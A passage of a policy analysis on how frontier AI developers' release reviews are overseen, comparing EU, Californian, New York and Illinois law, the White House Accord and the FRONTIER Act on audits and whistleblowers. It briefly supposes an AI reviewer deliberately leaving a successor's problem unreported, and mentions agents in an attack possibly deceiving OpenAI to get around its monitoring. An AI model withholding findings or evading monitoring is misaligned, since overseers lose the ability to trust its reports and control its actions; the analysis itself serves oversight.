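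Review by an AI model is less reliable when the reviewer is closely related to the model under review. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that language models could recognise their own writing and tended to rate it more highly than people did. A developer that uses one model to approve its successor may therefore have a reviewer that shares the successor's blind spots and tends to overrate its work. If the older model were misaligned, it might also deliberately leave a problem unreported.

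For now, outsiders can reasonably trust a review process in which an AI reviewer sorts transcripts, recalculates scores or compares a file with a checklist, as long as people check a sample of what it clears and the model under review can't access it. They shouldn't extend that trust to an AI system's verdict that another system is safe, because nobody has a large set of cases with known right answers on which to test such verdicts. A developer that relied on AI reviewers for an approval should state which model did the reviewing, what it cleared on its own and how much of that a person read.

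### The case for visible rules

Although review procedures can fail in many ways, the best argument for keeping them, instead of appointing somebody wise to decide, is that people can see when someone departs from a written rule. Toner could discover that two enhancements lacked approval only because OpenAI had a body whose job was to approve them, rather than leaving the decision to Altman's own judgement. Campbell could object to the Indian deployment, even though she thought the model fairly harmless, because the company had skipped a step it had promised to take.

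Written requirements also make it easier for outsiders to challenge a developer's safety reviews. Critics could attack Anthropic's revision in detail because they could read both versions. In February 2026 a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had broken California's new AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The two sides were arguing about written requirements. A safety lead's unrecorded judgement that the model seemed fine would have given them much less to argue about.

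Power would reply that people who know which deviations are visible will learn to avoid only those. That is a good reason for auditors to vary what they look at and to test both whether staff follow the procedure and whether it works. The objection doesn't support relying on unrecorded judgement instead, because such judgement is open to all the same pressures and leaves less evidence for anyone to find.

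A more serious limit is that noticing a deviation only helps if somebody can act on it. By November 2023, OpenAI's directors had noticed enough to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to McCauley's testimony, employees were then waiting to sell shares in a sale the company had arranged. Staff sided with Altman, Microsoft worked to bring him back, and the directors who had opposed him gave up their seats.

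## What do laws and public agreements require of developers and their auditors?

OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive but couldn't make the dismissal last. A government depends less on a company's staff and investors than its directors do, so it can fine a developer, demand its files or, in some places, take a model off the market. The European Union and three American states now have laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risks. These laws mostly require developers to have a safety framework and follow it. Only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit of whether developers follow their frameworks, starting in 2028.

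### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses such a risk. These companies must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act doesn't specify who inside a company decides that a model is safe enough.

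The safety and security chapter of the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice gives much of the detail on how developers can meet the requirements of the EU AI Act. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that haven't signed have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

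A signatory has to write a framework, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and make particular people responsible for managing risk and for checking that work. Around the time a model goes on sale, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. At least once a year, the company itself must assess whether it has followed its framework and record any departures and the reasons for them.

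NPR reported that the Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them. The code is stricter. A signatory must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate its model for systemic risks unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed such an assessment, or the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. If it skips the outside evaluation, it must explain why in its report to the AI Office. Under the code, the outsiders' job is to test the model, and they could do that well without learning whether the company's own reviewers had met before the launch.

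Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine a model, including its source code, or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

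These are the strongest powers any authority has over frontier developers, but the public may see little of the results. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Act may also not cover models that only the developer's staff use, because its duties apply to models on the European market.

### California and New York

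California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework. It must describe how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. They can choose almost any review procedure, including one in which the chief executive decides alone.

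Developers must also publish a report with each new model, send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, and report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

Neither state requires an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But California has begun to prepare for a market in audits. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to act on the selection and regulation of "independent verification organizations", bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state register of AI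 auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The register could help customers check whether an auditor is qualified, but neither bill appears to require developers to hire one.

### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) largely copies California's requirements and adds an audit. Each large developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's main duties, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The duties include following the developer's own framework, so the audit covers internal procedure.

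The auditor must say whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any material deviation and the reason for it. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. If a framework lets executives override the safety panel, as OpenAI's does, the auditor would naturally discuss that in this assessment.

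The Act entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid notes or copies. These limits are reasonable for a description of how to get around a safeguard, but they would make it hard to compare several hundred records with a list of rules. The Act does not expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff.

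The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get the redacted copy. The Act gives them no clear right to the full report, though it exempts any full copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. An unfavourable audit doesn't stop it from releasing a model.

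Illinois's incident rules also count a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and California's definition is much the same. July's attack on Hugging Face therefore probably wouldn't have qualified on that ground, although it might have qualified on another if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring. California's suit over the attack relies on more general laws.

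### The White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

The chief executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its terms amount to "police yourselves", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

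Companies that signed the White House's AI accord agreed to have internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that hears from all of them. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the external auditor or evaluator is to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Accountants call this a test of operating effectiveness, which the Californian and New York laws don't require. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Its four commitments also don't specify what the outsider may see, whether anyone will publish the results, or what happens to a company that fulfils none of them.

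By 1 August, the federal government had completed its own voluntary arrangement for reviewing advanced models. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, officials wouldn't say whether they planned to publish it.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, goes much further. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six House sponsors, three from each party. The bill would require large developers to have a yearly audit of whether they had followed their frameworks, much as in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. The bill separates these two jobs, which earlier outside reviews have often mixed together.

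The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The penalty for defying such an order could reach $10 million a day. Ordinary violations could cost up to $1 million a day, so the penalty for a 90-day breach could reach $90 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

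Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it could show that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer hadn't carried out. This exception would give verifiers a good reason to put their doubts in writing. It may also tempt overcautious verifiers to list every weakness they can imagine, which would make their reports hard for a board to use.

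The bill hasn't passed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The July text would have stopped states from imposing their own new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, and its sponsors had the California, New York and Illinois laws in mind. The new version would reportedly override only weaker state laws and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

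### The instruments compared

| Instrument and status, December 2026 | Internal procedure | Who checks, with what access | What the public sees | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code: in force, enforceable since August | Signatories adopt a framework, set acceptable risk in advance and assess their own compliance yearly | The Commission can demand documents and models. Outsiders test models, with exceptions | Summaries, where necessary | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
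| California SB 53: in force | Publish a framework and follow it | No routine check of the files | Framework and model reports, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405: signed, still to be put into practice | No new duty on developers | The state will oversee verifiers and register auditors | A register of auditors | No penalty for developers |
| New York RAISE Act: from January 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it | A state office, but no required audit | Framework and model reports, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
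| Illinois SB 315: enacted, audits from 2028 | Publish a framework and follow it | A yearly auditor whom the developer chooses, with all materials reasonably necessary | Also a redacted audit report and a summary | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Accord: signed, voluntary | Controls, an internal checking team and a board committee | An outside auditor or evaluator, access unspecified | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |
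| FRONTIER Act: a bill, July text | Publish a framework that meets federal minimum standards and follow it | A yearly auditor, plus a licensed verifier with full access at the largest developers | Also a redacted audit report | Up to $1 million a day; emergency orders |

The state laws let developers set the minimum in their own frameworks, and fines for breaking a framework give them another reason to promise less. The FRONTIER Act would limit how little they could promise by imposing federal minimum requirements.

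The FRONTIER Act would also cover some companies that the state laws don't. A new developer with $60 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI over three years would need a yearly audit under the act. Illinois wouldn't treat it as a large developer, because its revenue is below the state's $500 million threshold.

### If the panel skipped a step

Suppose that in March 2029 a rival is about to launch, so the example panel of five approves a model without the written verdicts its rules require.

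In California or New York, anyone could read the framework and see that it required verdicts. But nobody would have to open the file, so the lapse would come out only if an employee reported it or the state investigated. Outsiders can still infer a little more from the published framework than that it exists, because the company would break the law by ignoring it. In Europe, the company should record the lapse in its yearly self-assessment, and the Commission could ask about it, but the public might never hear of it. Under the accord, an evaluator might notice the lapse and tell the board committee, but again the public might not hear of it.

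In Illinois, the auditor should report the missing verdicts as a deviation, and the developer would have to publish the auditor's report. An outsider could therefore infer from a clean report that the developer had substantially followed its procedure that year. No other law or public agreement now in force or enacted supports this inference.

Even this audit requirement has two weak points. First, the auditor compares the developer's conduct with the Act and the published framework, so if the framework states only that "a panel reviews each release", missing verdicts don't breach it. A careful auditor might still mention them in her assessment of internal controls. Second, the Act requires "generally accepted auditing standards" without specifying a level of assurance. The auditor does have to describe her method, and readers should check it before her conclusion.

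This evidence may not be available to outsiders until late 2028 or even 2029. The duty to hire an auditor starts in January 2028, but the Act sets no deadline for the first report. The duty to have a framework starts on the same day, so an early audit would have only a few months of required compliance to examine. Until the first report appears, outsiders who want to know whether a developer followed its procedure depend on voluntary arrangements such as METR's at Anthropic.

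### Whom staff may tell

The Illinois Act forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. It also forbids contracts that would stop those employees from making such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to directors and officers each quarter, except to anyone a report accuses. California has similar rules. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and there are none in the summary by Trahan's office of the FRONTIER Act's nine sections.

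The Illinois protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include a member of the example panel, but probably not a salesperson who knew the company had promised customers a launch date before the panel met. More general employment laws might help the salesperson.

The Act's list of people to whom such an employee may safely speak includes only the attorney general, the state agency, federal authorities, and colleagues with authority over her or the power to investigate. It omits outside evaluators such as METR, so it wouldn't clearly protect the kind of conversation for which two of the researchers dismissed by OpenAI say they lost their jobs. More surprisingly, it omits the auditor whom the Act requires the company to hire, so an employee who knows that someone altered a file is safer telling the attorney general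 than the auditor examining the files. Illinois could fix this by adding auditors to the list.

In the EU, the general whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act to the authorities or, in limited circumstances, to the public. This protection is broader than the Illinois list, but it is also designed mainly for reports to regulators, not for everyday conversations with an evaluator.

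### Should audits be compulsory?

The best argument for a legal duty is that evaluators have little leverage without one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, said outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. A developer can refuse to extend a voluntary test, but under a law like Illinois's, it would have to give auditors what they reasonably needed or risk a penalty.

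A legal duty would also cover developers that don't volunteer, and would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones because they spend time on assessments. OpenAI seems to agree in part. According to CNBC, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would prefer technical assessments to be compulsory at the federal level. A federal rule isn't bad just because a large company may find it cheaper to follow than several state rules.

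A common objection is that standards are too immature. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers don't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. This is a serious problem for the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, who would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, because there is no agreed way to make that comparison. The problem is much smaller for compliance audits like the one in Illinois, so legislators could reasonably require those now and leave judgements of adequacy until the methods improve.

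Auditors are scarce too. Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the supply of evaluators is "not robust enough right now", and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If ten companies each needed an annual audit that took eight people six months, the work would take 40 person-years a year, or most of METR's staff time. Sharing the work with accounting firms would ease the shortage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), discussing a different proposal, suggests that with only about five frontier developers, a government assessor might be faster to build and more independent than a new private industry. But governments would have to compete for the same experts while offering lower pay.

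The Illinois law looks weakest on auditor independence. It bars an auditor and a developer from holding a financial interest in each other, which would presumably stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, one of its investors. It also forbids paying for a favourable result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did when their auditors reported a small fraction of the true violations. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the auditor's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?" The law guarantees work for some auditor each year, but the developer can replace one who wrote an unfavourable report. Illinois could have the state assign the auditor and keep the rest of the law.

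An audit may also come too late to find out what happened. Germer's *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (2026), an opinion article about the FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Illinois requires developers to keep unredacted copies of what they publish, but it doesn't list which records of a release decision they must create. A developer that keeps poor minutes might therefore be harder to fault than one that keeps good ones, unless the auditor treats missing records as a failure of internal control.

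The last objection is that a certificate may give false comfort, since a developer with a lax framework could pass its audit every year. This is a good reason not to call the result a safety certificate, and especially not to attach legal privileges to it. Under an early draft of California's SB 813, courts in some lawsuits would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. CalMatters' summary of the enacted version does not mention this presumption. Without it, a developer has less reason to seek out a lenient certifier, and a court can still consider whether the model was safe.
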